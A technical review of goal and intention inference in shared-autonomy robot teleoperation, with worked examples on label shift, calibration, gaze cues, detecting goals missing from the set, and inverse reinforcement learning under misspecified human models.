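Reddy and colleagues recommended supervised prediction from recordings labelled with the true goal for cases where the goals can be listed but the operator cannot be modelled. Hoffman and colleagues describe a simple example, in which Tsitos and colleagues tracked people's wrists during 400 reaches toward four positions. Linear regression and support vector machines, which predict the target directly from the movement, did better than naive Bayes, which first estimates how people move toward each target. They also did better than decision trees, which predict the target directly too, so the comparison is only weak evidence that direct prediction works better.

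### When some goals become more common

A Bayesian filter keeps the likelihood, P(signals | goal), separate from the starting probability of each goal. A classifier learns P(goal | signals) directly, so its predictions also reflect how often each goal occurred in the training data.

Suppose that in the two-goal example, a network learns the exact probabilities from recordings of an operator who wanted A 90% of the time. The operator then moves to a kitchen where A and B are equally common goals.

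| Input | Network's belief in A | Belief in A after correction |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| forward | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| right | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The network's top answer is A whatever the operator does, so in the new kitchen it is right half the time. To correct the output, one multiplies each goal's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. For "right", the multiplication gives 0.55 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.31 for A and 0.45 × 0.5/0.1 = 2.25 for B, which rescales to a probability of 0.12 for A. The corrected answers are right about three quarters of the time. In a Bayesian filter, one makes the same correction by replacing the starting probabilities.

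*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls this kind of change label shift and shows how to estimate the new frequencies without new labels. Suppose a classifier predicts A 80% of the time when the goal is A and 30% of the time when it is B. If it predicts A 55% of the time in the new kitchen, the operator must want A half the time, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. This method does not work with the top predictions of the network in the table, because they are always A. It also assumes that people with a given goal behave as before, so a new operator with a different steering style can make the estimate wrong.

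### An action and the mission behind it

*I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Vision-Intention Model (VIM), which describes the operator's goal in words rather than choosing it from a list. VIM is a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text. From camera images of a remotely controlled robot, it predicts the current action, such as "pick up the apple", and the mission it serves, such as "put the apple on the plate". An assistant needs to know the mission to continue the task, since the operator might instead be picking up the apple to hand it to somebody.

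The data come from 6,600 existing recordings from eleven robot sources. GPT-5.6 Sol split each recording's written instruction into actions and grouped them into missions. A second model, Qwen3.7-Plus, located the actions in the video, and people checked about half of the recordings. This produced 13,653 labelled actions and 9,702 missions, so at least 59% of the missions must consist of a single action. For these, the mission label probably adds little information to the action label. The labels also reflect a language model's interpretation of the instruction, which may differ from what the operator intended at that moment.

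Jia and colleagues built VIM from Qwen3.5-27B, an open vision-language model, by training a small set of added parameters for about 13 hours on one graphics processor. For each prediction, VIM receives four images per camera and a list of the actions already completed in the current mission. They set aside 550 of the 6,600 recordings for testing and scored each predicted sentence by the cosine similarity between its numerical representation and that of the label, where 1 is a perfect match.

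| | Action | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.563 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.581 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3.5-27B without the extra training | 0.581 | 0.564 |
| VIM | 0.825 | 0.821 |
| VIM, both labels in the training data | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| VIM, neither label in the training data | 0.726 | 0.717 |

These scores measure how similar the prediction is to the correct label, not how often it is right, so "pick up the banana" can score well when the correct label is "pick up the apple". Part of VIM's lead may therefore come from having learned how the labels are worded. In a second test, Jia and colleagues ranked all 726 action labels in the test set by their similarity to the prediction. The correct label was in the top ten 77% of the time for VIM and at most 39% of the time for the other models.

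VIM remains well ahead on unseen labels, which is encouraging, but an unseen label is not always a new goal. "Pick up the silver pot lid" counts as unseen if the training data contain only "pick up the pot lid". Jia and colleagues also split the training and test data by recording, not by operator, so the scores do not separately measure how well VIM works with new people. *SUBTA* (2026) tests a system for remote assembly with two robot arms on new people by repeatedly training on all participants but one. The overall task was easier to predict than the momentary action.

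### How much the scene gives away

VIM already scores 0.776 for both action and mission at the very start of an action. Near the end, the scores are 0.855 and 0.849. A version that received only the first image from each camera, along with the list of completed actions, still averaged 0.793 and 0.792. Most of the score therefore comes from the scene and the earlier actions, and watching the current movement adds little. (The first image can contain some evidence of the operator's behaviour, for instance if the gripper is already close to the apple.)

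A guess from the scene is often good, like a sensible starting probability in a Bayesian filter. But a network that has learned that eggs go into egg trays may predict the tray even when the operator wants the egg in a bowl. Nobody can look up the weight the network gives to the scene and reduce it.

Jia and colleagues also tested VIM on a real robot arm, in scenes that were not in its training data. The operator steered with a sensor glove, and VIM proposed a mission as a sentence. If the operator approved it, a second network used the sentence as its instruction for moving the arm. The test covered five tasks with five trials each. In two of the tasks, the operator wanted either the apple or the banana from the same scene, so VIM could not identify the goal from the scene alone.

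Operators spent 34.6% less time steering with VIM than with GPT-4o in its place, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. In a task that involved sweeping up trash with a tool, neither GPT model predicted a usable mission. VIM took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds to respond, compared with about two seconds for Luna and more than three for GPT-4o, by which time a short movement may be over. Less steering did not always shorten the task, because the second network moves the arm more slowly than a skilled operator.

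### Why the eyes arrive first

Gaze shows which of several objects the operator is attending to, which is hard to guess from the scene alone. *Grasp-HGN* (2025) describes networks that choose a grasp from a camera image. Without the user's gaze point, their accuracy on new images stalled at 68% because they overfitted the training images. Marking the gaze point on the image with a green star raised average accuracy by about 10%.

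The eyes usually reach an object before the hand because the brain needs the object's location to plan the movement, and nerve signals take time. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, measured this lead in people controlling a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset. In a table-clearing task, the operator's gaze settled near the next object a median of 1.67 seconds before the gripper closed, and near the object's destination 0.93 seconds before the gripper opened.

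*Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (Fuchs and Belardinelli, 2021) tries to infer the goal from gaze, using probabilistic hidden Markov models rather than neural networks. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and used a hand controller to move a simulated gripper. They picked up one of three cylinders and put it down at one of three places, which gives three possible intentions for picking up and three for putting down. Each intention has its own model of how gaze moves between targets, the gripper and other objects. The system calculates how likely the observed gaze is under each model and picks the intention with the highest likelihood.

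A second version had only two models, one for picking up and one for putting down, and applied them to each object in turn, so it can handle additional objects without new training. Both versions also received the state of the grasp button, which largely distinguishes picking from placing.

| Accuracy | With grasp button | Gaze only |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, cylinders in a row | 78% | 54% |
| Six models, cylinders in a triangle | 75% | 52% |
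| Two models, cylinders in a row | 88% | 55% |
| Two models, cylinders in a triangle | 90% | 59% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time with the button and 17% without it. The six-model version gave a prediction for about 77% of each action, so its first prediction came, on average, about a quarter of the way through. The system coped well with a new arrangement of objects, even though all its training data came from the row.

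The evidence for new users is much weaker. Because of the pandemic, the only participants were four members of the project, including Fuchs and Belardinelli. Two of the four supplied the training data, and the test results combine data from all four.

Remote control also changes where people look. Participants often watched the gripper, although people rarely look at their own hand when they reach for something. After a grasp, they kept looking at the cylinder for about the first 30% of the next movement to check that it was moving with the gripper. Gaze can mislead even when it is on the right object. *GRAZE* (2026), which describes a network that generates grasps from early gaze, reports that people sometimes look at the top of an object but grasp it by the body.

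### A neural predictor for people it has never seen

In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) used a neural network and tested it only on people whose data it had not been trained on. They are developing a device that should support the intended movements of people with tremor or ataxia (poor coordination), but not their involuntary ones. Their data come from 32 people who cooked while wearing a camera and an eye tracker. The network receives two seconds of gaze, hand positions and image colours, and predicts which of 21 kinds of action, such as "cut" or "pour", will begin half a second later.

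Its top prediction was correct 40% of the time, and the right action was among its top five 70% of the time. These figures are far below Fuchs and Belardinelli's, but the task is harder because the network must choose among 21 classes instead of six and predict the action before it starts. A different network design did about equally well, so Gaus and colleagues attribute the limited accuracy to ambiguity in the data.

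Gaze was the least important of the three signals. Removing either the hand data or the colour data reduced accuracy almost to chance, while including gaze improved it only moderately. The colour data record how much of each colour the image contains, not where the objects are. They may partly reflect which way the person's head is turned, but they may also let the network recognise a stage of cooking without any evidence of what the person is about to do.

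### Confidence that matches accuracy

An assistant with a 40% hit rate can still be useful if it acts only when it is likely to be right. This requires *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.40 for Gaus and colleagues' network. Since the network was mostly overconfident, its average confidence must have been around 80%, twice its accuracy.

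Like most classifiers, the network turns a score $s_g$ for each goal into a probability with the softmax formula. A common repair, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a number $T$ first:

$$P(g \mid x) \;=\; \frac{\exp(s_g(x)/T)}{\sum_{g'} \exp(s_{g'}(x)/T)}$$

This has the same form as the noisily rational model, with $1/T$ in place of $\beta$, but $T$ corrects the classifier's errors rather than describing the operator. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. Gaus and colleagues chose $T$ using data from people outside the training set, which reduced the calibration error to 0.07. Fitting a rising curve from confidence to observed accuracy instead reduced it to 0.04.

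Gaus and colleagues then replayed the recordings and let the assistant act only when its confidence was above a threshold. When it acted about half the time, roughly 65% of its actions were correct, and when it acted about a quarter of the time, close to 80% were. If the calibration error above the threshold is small, the accuracy of the assistant's actions cannot fall far below the threshold. They note that tremor and ataxia could upset the calibration, and they have not yet tested this with patients.

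Networks can also be underconfident. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026) used a vision-language model to score five possible instructions for a robot arm. The model was right 79% of the time, but its confidence was too low, giving a calibration error of 39.7%. Setting the temperature $T$ to 0.16 reduced the error to 7.6%.

Du and colleagues then passed these probabilities through a filter like Jain and Argall's, with a 10% chance of a goal change per update. Wrong switches between goals fell from 3.8% to 1.1%, but the calibration error rose to 17.3%. This time the error came from overconfidence, probably because the filter counts nearly identical images as separate evidence. The filter also uses the network's P(goal | signals) where Bayes' rule requires a likelihood. This is harmless when all goals are equally common in training,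 as they were here, but with the network from the kitchen example, every uninformative "forward" push would multiply the odds on A by nine.

### Goals outside the labels

Calibration describes how reliable a network is on inputs like those used to check it. The network in the kitchen example was perfectly calibrated for the first kitchen but badly wrong in the second. A novel goal is a worse problem because none of the network's labels is correct. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out that correcting for label frequencies cannot recover a label that is missing from the candidates.

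Confidence can even increase as the input becomes less familiar. Suppose cup A stands 5 cm to the left of centre and cup B 5 cm to the right, and people's hands end up in a bell curve around the cup they want, with a standard deviation of 3.2 cm. The ideal classifier for a hand $x$ cm to the left of centre is

$$P(A \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

At cup A, the formula gives a belief in A of 0.993. If the operator reaches for a phone 20 cm to the left, which is not among the goals, that belief rises above 0.99999999, because the formula measures only how much better A explains the position than B does. The likelihood under A is about 77,000 times lower at the phone than at the cup, which is a clear sign that something is wrong. A network that learns only P(goal | signals) does not provide this likelihood.

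Fuchs and Belardinelli's system does use such a check, giving no prediction if no model's likelihood exceeds a threshold. They used it for moments when gaze was moving between targets and did not test it with a novel goal. The check would also miss some cases, because the likelihood for an object midway between the cups is still 29% of its peak, which is not unusually low.

Gaus and colleagues include an "other" class, but it consists of rare actions from the same kitchens, so the system might not assign a truly new action to it. Their calibration figures, like those of Du and colleagues, cover only known classes, so they don't measure how often the system would reject an unknown goal.

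A network can also output a set of goals large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability, a method called conformal prediction. Heman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Segmentation for Human-to-Robot Assembly Teleoperation*, tried this on remote assembly of a toy car, with only nine robot demonstrations for fine-tuning. The sets contained the right action 95% of the time, but they averaged 17 of the 22 possible actions, too many to help an assistant choose. They also could not include any action outside those 22.

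VIM can describe a goal that is not on any list, but it gives no calibrated confidence, so the operator has to check every proposal. One could ask such a model the same question several times and treat agreement as confidence. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* (Du, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of combining five answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about kitchen videos. The method that most often included the right action in its top ten was also the worst calibrated for its first choice, and a single answer was better calibrated than any of the combinations.

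A correct description also helps only if the robot can carry it out. The network that moves the arm in Jia and colleagues' system learned from 100 to 130 demonstrations of each of the five tasks, so the robot might fail at a sixth task even if the system predicted it correctly. In a study with 12 people, Du, Bowman and Zhang blended the operator's commands with those of such a network according to confidence in the goal alone. With small Lego pieces that were not in the training data, people succeeded in 25% of trials, compared with 71% when they steered alone. When the blending weight also depended on how consistent the network's planned movements were, success rose to 83%. Part of that gain may come from the robot helping less, since the extra factor can only reduce its share of control.

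## A robot arm that notices an unknown goal and learns it from demonstrations

A robot that considers only cups A and B as possible goals can become nearly certain of one even if the operator is reaching for the phone. Suppose the operator's push has a probability of 0.02 if the goal is cup A and 0.001 if it is cup B. The push is unlikely for either goal, but 20 times more likely for A. With equal starting probabilities, the belief in A becomes 0.02/0.021, or 95%, and a second push with the same likelihoods raises it to 99.8%.

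Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, attribute the problem to the rescaling step, which divides each goal's probability by the sum over the listed goals and so discards the information that all the likelihoods were low. They simulated an arm with two known goals and moved it along the best path to a third, unknown goal. The belief in one of the known goals soon reached almost 1, so a blending rule based on belief would have left the operator with no control. Hindsight optimisation doesn't prevent this by averaging over the goals, because the weights come from the same belief.

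Dragan and Srinivasa's rule, which bases the blending weight on the distance from the predicted goal, failed in a different way. The path to the missing goal passed close to a known one, so the assistant took over and steered toward the known goal.

### Confidence from the extra cost of a path

Designers usually fix β in advance to describe how well people steer. Zurek and colleagues estimate it separately for each goal while the operator is steering, and use it to measure how well that goal explains the path so far. Every goal in their system is a cost function. For reaching a cup, it can be the distance to the cup, added up along the path.

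The assistant first calculates $S_g$, the extra cost of the operator's detour if the goal is $g$, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's path formula. For a path of $t$ steps in $k$ dimensions of movement, the likelihood is then roughly proportional to

$$\beta^{\,tk/2}\, e^{-\beta S_g}$$

A high β concentrates the probability on paths close to the best one, which suits a small $S_g$ and penalises a large one. The likelihood peaks where the derivative of its logarithm, $tk/(2\beta) - S_g$, is zero, so the best estimate is

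$$\hat\beta_g \;=\; \frac{t\,k}{2\,S_g}$$

The assistant picks the most probable goal and gives the operator a share of $\min(1, 1/\hat\beta_g)$ of the executed command. (Zurek and colleagues call this share α, so their α is the operator's part and not the assistant's.) With 10 steps and 3 dimensions, the results are:

| Extra cost | Estimated β | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
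| 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 |

The boundary is at β = 1, the value that earlier assistants typically assumed. Under this model, an operator with a β of 1 has an average extra cost of $tk/2$, or 15 in the example, so the operator keeps full control whenever the path's extra cost is at least that high.

Now suppose the extra cost is 60 for cup A and 70 for cup B. With β fixed at 1, the odds on A are $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to one. Estimating β for each cup instead gives 0.25 for A and 0.21 for B. A is still the better explanation, but both values are far too low for the assistant to act on.

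The estimate of β is unreliable at the start of a movement. After one step with an extra cost of 0.1, β is 15 and the operator's share is 7%. Zurek and colleagues therefore add a constant to $S_g$ in the longer version of their paper. With a constant of 5, β after that first step is 0.29, and the assistant waits.

The boundary also depends on the units of cost. In the earlier paper *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use β in the same way to infer what a robot should do. They point out that doubling every cost and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. If a designer doubled the cost function in the last row of the table, the same path would give the operator a share of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Bobu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the overall size of the cost weights.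 A goal set that mixes hand-written and learned cost functions needs a similar precaution, or one goal will get control more easily than another just because of the scale of its cost function.

When β is below a threshold for every goal, the assistant concludes that the operator's goal is missing from the set and asks for demonstrations.

### From demonstrations to a cost function

To learn the missing goal, Zurek and colleagues use maximum-entropy IRL. It describes paths by features, which are measurable properties such as length or time spent near an obstacle. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the method looks for the most evenly spread ("maximum-entropy") probabilities over paths whose average features match those of the demonstrations. This leads back to the noisily rational model, with β absorbed into the cost:

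$$P(\text{path}) \;\propto\; e^{-C(\text{path})}$$

A path with a cost of 2 is therefore 2.7 times as probable as one with a cost of 3. In the basic version, the cost is a weighted sum of the features, and learning means finding the weights. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the gradient, which gives the direction of each adjustment to the weights, is the difference between the features in the demonstrations and those the model predicts.

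For example, an arm can carry a cup of coffee to the table by a direct path that spends 4 seconds above a laptop or by a detour that spends 1 second there. The cost is $w$ times the number of seconds above the laptop. At $w = 0$ both paths are equally probable, so the model predicts an average of 2.5 seconds. The operator takes the detour in four of five demonstrations, for an average of 1.6 seconds. This is less than predicted, so $w$ is too low and the learning raises it. The two averages match at $w = 0.46$, where the model gives the detour a probability of 0.8. If the operator had taken the detour all five times, the averages would never match and $w$ would grow without limit, so in practice the learning has to stop early or penalise large weights.

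A weighted sum works only if somebody has chosen the right features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces it with a neural network that assigns a reward to each state. The training signal is now the gap between how often the demonstrators visited each state and how often the model expects them to. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, uses this gap to adjust the network's parameters. This raises the reward for states that people visited more often than expected and lowers it for states they visited less often.

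Nobody can count visits to every position of a seven-joint arm, so Zurek and colleagues compare whole paths instead. For a network with parameters $\phi$, the gradient is approximately

$$\frac{1}{|D^*|}\sum_{\tau \in D^*} \nabla_\phi C_\phi(\tau) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_\phi|}\sum_{\tau \in D_\phi} \nabla_\phi C_\phi(\tau)$$

Here $D^*$ contains the operator's demonstrations and $D_\phi$ contains near-optimal paths that a motion planner computes for the network's current costs. Each training step lowers the cost of the demonstrated paths and raises the cost of the planner's paths. Once the two sets are similar, the averages nearly cancel and learning slows.

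The assistant adds the trained network to its goal set as another cost function. It then calculates an extra cost and a β for the new goal, as it does for the distance to a cup, so the same set can include both pouring and reaching. Planning grows in proportion to the number of goals, although the assistant can compute the plans for different goals in parallel.

### Many cost functions for the same movements

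Demonstrations never determine a single cost function. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the problem ill-posed, because many sets of weights reproduce the demonstrated features. The maximum-entropy principle narrows the choice by selecting probabilities for paths, but different cost functions can produce the same probabilities.

In the coffee example, the operator might be sitting right behind the laptop, so the coffee is close to the operator whenever it is above the laptop. A weight of 0.46 on the laptop, 0.46 on the operator or 0.23 on each then predicts identical behaviour. The predictions differ once somebody moves the laptop, because the first cost function keeps the coffee away from the laptop's new position and the second keeps it away from the operator.

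Bobu and colleagues produced this situation with twelve participants, who guided a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's possible cost functions combined efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The researchers asked participants to keep the cup away from their bodies, which was not one of these features. From one starting position, β was correctly low for every combination. From another, some participants' paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop. For one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

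An assistant that only has to repeat a movement in the same scene can succeed even if its explanation of the movement is wrong. Detecting a new goal is harder, because β stays high whenever a listed goal happens to fit the path.

### Eleven users and a simulated arm

The pandemic kept Zurek and colleagues out of the laboratory, so 11 people steered a simulated JACO arm with eight keys on a keyboard. Ten were men, all were between 20 and 30, and most had a technical background. They had to reach a goal in the assistant's set, reach a goal missing from the set, and pour out a cup at a location also missing from it. Before each task they saw an example of the path to follow. They did the tasks without help, with distance-based blending, and with the new method. Afterwards they gave five demonstrations of each missing goal and repeated those two tasks with the learned cost functions.

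With the known goal, the new method required significantly fewer keypresses than steering alone and kept the arm significantly closer to the example path. It was at most slightly worse than blending, so its caution did little harm in this case.

When the robot didn't know the goal, participants had to press keys to counteract the blending assistant, which kept pulling toward a known one. The new method left them in control, required significantly less effort than blending (p = 0.0005) and produced significantly smaller deviations (p = 0.005). Its results were close to those for steering alone. Blending seemed to give smoother movements in the pouring task, but only because it took people to the wrong place and kept them from pouring.

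After the demonstrations, the assistant helped with both tasks. Reaching the formerly missing goal took fewer keypresses, though the movements were no smoother or more accurate. Pouring, the more complex task, was smoother and took less effort. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since participants had performed each movement at least five more times by then. They also repeated the tasks they had just demonstrated, so the study does not test whether the learned cost functions work for a different cup or pouring location.

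Participants rated whether the robot understood the task, made it effortless and gave useful assistance. Both forms of assistance scored well for the known goal. For the missing goals, every method scored poorly except the new one after it had learned them. Withdrawing at the right moment did not improve the robot's ratings, which is unsurprising because none of the three questions covered it.

### A clumsy operator with a familiar goal

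The formula for β uses the length of the path, the number of dimensions and the extra cost, but not the cause of that cost. An operator with a tremor who reaches for a known cup at an extra cost of 60 therefore gets a β of 0.25, the same as a steady operator with the same extra cost who is heading for something unlisted. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator with a known goal might seem to have a novel one, but they did not test this, and their participants were young adults using a keyboard.

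The consequences fall on the people who need assistance most. The assistant withdraws when it should help, then asks for demonstrations, which the operator must give unaided. If the training succeeds, the goal set contains the same cup twice. A blending rule like Jain and Argall's, which uses the difference in probability between the two most likely goals, would then stop working for that cup because the two copies would share the probability equally. The β rule avoids this particular problem because it evaluates each goal separately.

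A personal baseline would prevent many false alarms. Jain had already fitted a separate β to each person for ordinary goal inference, and an assistant could compare the current estimate with the operator's usual value instead of with 1. However, this makes novel goals harder to detect. Under Zurek and colleagues' model, a steady operator whose usual β is 5 has an average extra cost of 3 after ten steps, with a standard deviation of 0.8. For a clumsy operator whose usual β is 0.25, the average is 60 and the standard deviation 15.5. A novel goal that adds 15 to the extra cost would therefore be easy to detect in the steady operator, at about 19 standard deviations above normal, but hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the clumsy one, at about one.

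The direction of the errors could provide better evidence. A tremor pushes the hand to both sides of the best path, while an operator with a different goal drifts steadily to one side. Combining the errors into one extra cost discards this difference.

Bobu and colleagues' demonstrations also show that people can look clumsy when they are not. Participants were asked to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot knew. The robot measured closeness by adding up the distance to the table along the whole path, so its ideal path dropped to table height immediately and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually. From a single demonstration, the robot often could not clearly distinguish this model mismatch from an unknown aim.

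All 12 demonstrations together identified the right feature with reasonably high confidence. Bobu and colleagues expect more input to help in the opposite case too, when the operator's aim is not on the robot's list. A listed aim may explain any single path by chance, but eventually none will explain all of them. This is encouraging for a task the operator performs every morning, but less useful for an assistant that has to decide within a few seconds whether to let go of the arm.

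For physical corrections, where a person pushes on a moving robot, Bobu and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a learned one. They compared the strength of each push with the weakest push that would have had the same effect on a known feature. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the cup a little gets a low β for "closer to the table", because a light push straight down would have lowered it just as much. They collected pushes from 12 other people and told them what to correct, so they knew which pushes concerned a known feature. Those pushes had significantly higher β than the rest (p = 0.0017). From the distributions of β for the two kinds of push, the robot can calculate the probability that a new push concerns a known feature.

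The distributions come from a group of people, though, and the values for known features varied widely with how well the participants pushed, so a weak or inaccurate push for a known reason can still look like a push for an unknown one. Bobu and colleagues' robot also responds to a low β in the opposite way to Zurek and colleagues'. It largely ignores a correction it cannot explain and continues with its plan. This keeps it from learning the wrong thing, but in shared autonomy it would override the operator just when the operator wanted something new.

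### Learning what is normal for one operator

*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) drops the goal set and its cost functions. Its assistant records everything the operator does and retrains three neural networks between tasks. One network summarises the operator's recent inputs, another uses the summary to predict what the operator would do next, and the third, a detector, estimates whether the current input resembles earlier ones. The blending weight rises and falls with the detector's output. Each task provides training data for the next, so the operator needs no separate teaching phase.

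Jonnavittula and colleagues create the detector's training examples of unfamiliar behaviour by distorting stored movements with noise. An unusually shaky reach for a familiar cup resembles these examples, so the detector can confuse clumsiness with novelty. This is less likely for an operator who has always had a tremor, because the familiar examples also contain the tremor.

Their mathematical analysis quantifies the trade-off for movement along a line. When an operator returns to a known goal and their inputs have the usual standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives the assistant an average share of control of 0.56. If the scatter triples on a bad day, that share falls to 0.25. Noise helps when the goal is new, because noisy inputs look unfamiliar and the assistant gives up control sooner, so the operator ends up closer to the target.

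New goals are hardest to handle when they are close to an old one. Suppose the scatter is 10 cm and the assistant's share of control can rise to 0.8. If the new goal is 15 cm from the old one, the operator's inputs look so familiar that the assistant uses its full share, and in the worst case the hand stops 12 cm from where the operator wants it. At 50 cm, the same analysis limits the error to less than 2 mm. Simulated errors for nearby goals were smaller than the worst case, but this is still a drawback in a kitchen, where a new cup usually stands next to the old ones.

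Jonnavittula and colleagues also ran three user studies, including a pilot with a disabled person who regularly uses such an arm. They report that the system matched existing methods on known tasks and outperformed them on new ones.

### Adding "none of the above"

*Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) still describes recognising a new goal as an open problem. One simple approach is to add "something else" to the set of goals, but it needs a likelihood like any other goal. If random steering would produce each push in the opening example with a probability of 0.1, the probability of "something else" reaches 83% after one push and 96% after two. The same pushes from a shaky operator who wants cup A would give the same result, so this approach still can't distinguish shaky steering from an unknown goal.

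Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, return full control to the operator when the inputs match none of the goals that a language model has proposed. Du and colleagues' system reduces its help when the robot's own planned movements are inconsistent, but it still divides the probability among a fixed list of instructions. Its measure of consistency can therefore detect an unreliable robot but not a goal missing from the list. Its blending formula penalizes disagreement with the operator only slightly. When the system is fully confident in both the goal and its own movements, its share is 95% if the operator pushes the same way and 88% if the operator pushes in exactly the opposite direction.

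*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) comes closest to a general answer. The robot receives an instruction, such as "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and generates ten possible movements. A network predicts the outcome of each movement, and a vision-language model describes each outcome in a sentence. A second model then chooses the sentence that fits the instruction, or "none of the above".

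Asked directly, such models are overconfident. If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, the model tends to accept that hole and overlook the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list the possible intentions first and then combine them:

$$P(\text{option}) \;=\; \sum_{\text{intention}} P(\text{option} \mid \text{intention})\, P(\text{intention} \mid \text{instruction})$$

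If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the user being left-handed, it now also assigns about 0.1 to "none of the above", because no available movement would suit a left-handed user.

Conformal prediction then turns these probabilities into a decision. In each of 80 calibration runs, Yuan and colleagues recorded the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option, and set a cut-off that about 85% of the runs met. The robot then keeps every option above the cut-off. If one movement is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to take over and correct the movement, and it trains a small additional network on the corrections.

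The table shows the average share of each movement during which a person had to intervene. In the second column, the person watched the robot and decided when to step in. In the third, the robot asked for help when several copies of its control network disagreed.

| Task | Act, ask or learn | Person decides | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Insert a block in a hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
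| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Yuan and colleagues count a question as one step of intervention, which favours their method, although answering a question is easier than steering. The method's advantage over a watchful person is small for the block task but clear for the others. The 85% guarantee applies only to situations like those in the calibration runs, where each task had two possible outcomes, such as a clean bin and a dirty one.

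The method distinguishes an unclear instruction from a movement the robot cannot perform, which a low β would not do. But the operator states the goal in words, so the method never infers it from their steering, and the experiments do not test whether the system would mistake a tremor for a new goal.

Like the robot arm, a joystick assistant would do well to ask an easy question before a more demanding one. When β is low for every goal, the assistant could name the most likely goal and ask for a yes or no, which takes one button press or one puff on a straw. A "yes" would mean that the operator's inputs are noisier than the model expects, so the assistant should adjust its likelihood and keep helping. Only a "no" would justify asking for five demonstrations, since the operator finds steering difficult.

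## What a wrong model of people does to inferred rewards

When an operator's inputs do not fit the model, IRL handles extra noise much better than a consistent lean in one direction. Suppose an operator repeatedly chooses between option A, worth 1 to them, and option B, worth 0.8. The assistant uses the noisily rational model with β = 1, which predicts that the operator will choose A about 55% of the time.

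If the operator's true β is 0.5, they choose A 52.5% of the time. With enough choices, the assistant infers a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.2, but it still ranks A first. Now suppose β is 1 but B is easier to reach, which acts like a hidden bonus of 0.5 for B. The operator then chooses A only 43% of the time, and the assistant concludes that B is worth 0.3 more than A. If the robot does the reaching, ease no longer matters and the operator would want A.

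More data helps in the first case, although reliably distinguishing 52.5% from 50% takes about 1,500 choices. In the second case, more data only increases the assistant's confidence in its mistaken inference.

### Errors that leave the ranking intact

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which departures from a model are always harmless, given unlimited data. Under the weaker of their two standards, an error in the reward is harmless if the best behaviour stays the same. Under the stricter one, the inferred reward must rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward. For example, an inferred reward that is always double the true one meets both standards.

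| Model the assistant uses | Departures that never change the best behaviour | Departures that never change the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | none | none |
| Noisily rational | any, if all actions sometimes occur and the best are the most common | only a wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | no simple description | only a wrong noise setting |

The noisier operator in the opening example passes because A remains the more common choice, but the operator with the hidden bonus fails. The maximum-entropy model also assigns value to varied behaviour later on, so it can predict that people will often take an action that is not the best.

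*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar result for rewards that a robot will reuse under different conditions. According to the paper, a wrong β only multiplies the inferred reward by the ratio of the true β to the assumed one, which is why the gap in the example halves. If the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the task, the learned reward carries over to new conditions about as well as the mistaken reward the demonstrator was acting on.

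With little data, a wrong β does harm reward inference. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, inferred rewards from five pieces of feedback at a time. When the simulated people were very noisy, assuming β = 1 gave much worse results than fitting β to each person. Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it, because after a single bad choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best explanations even when the assumed β is far too low.

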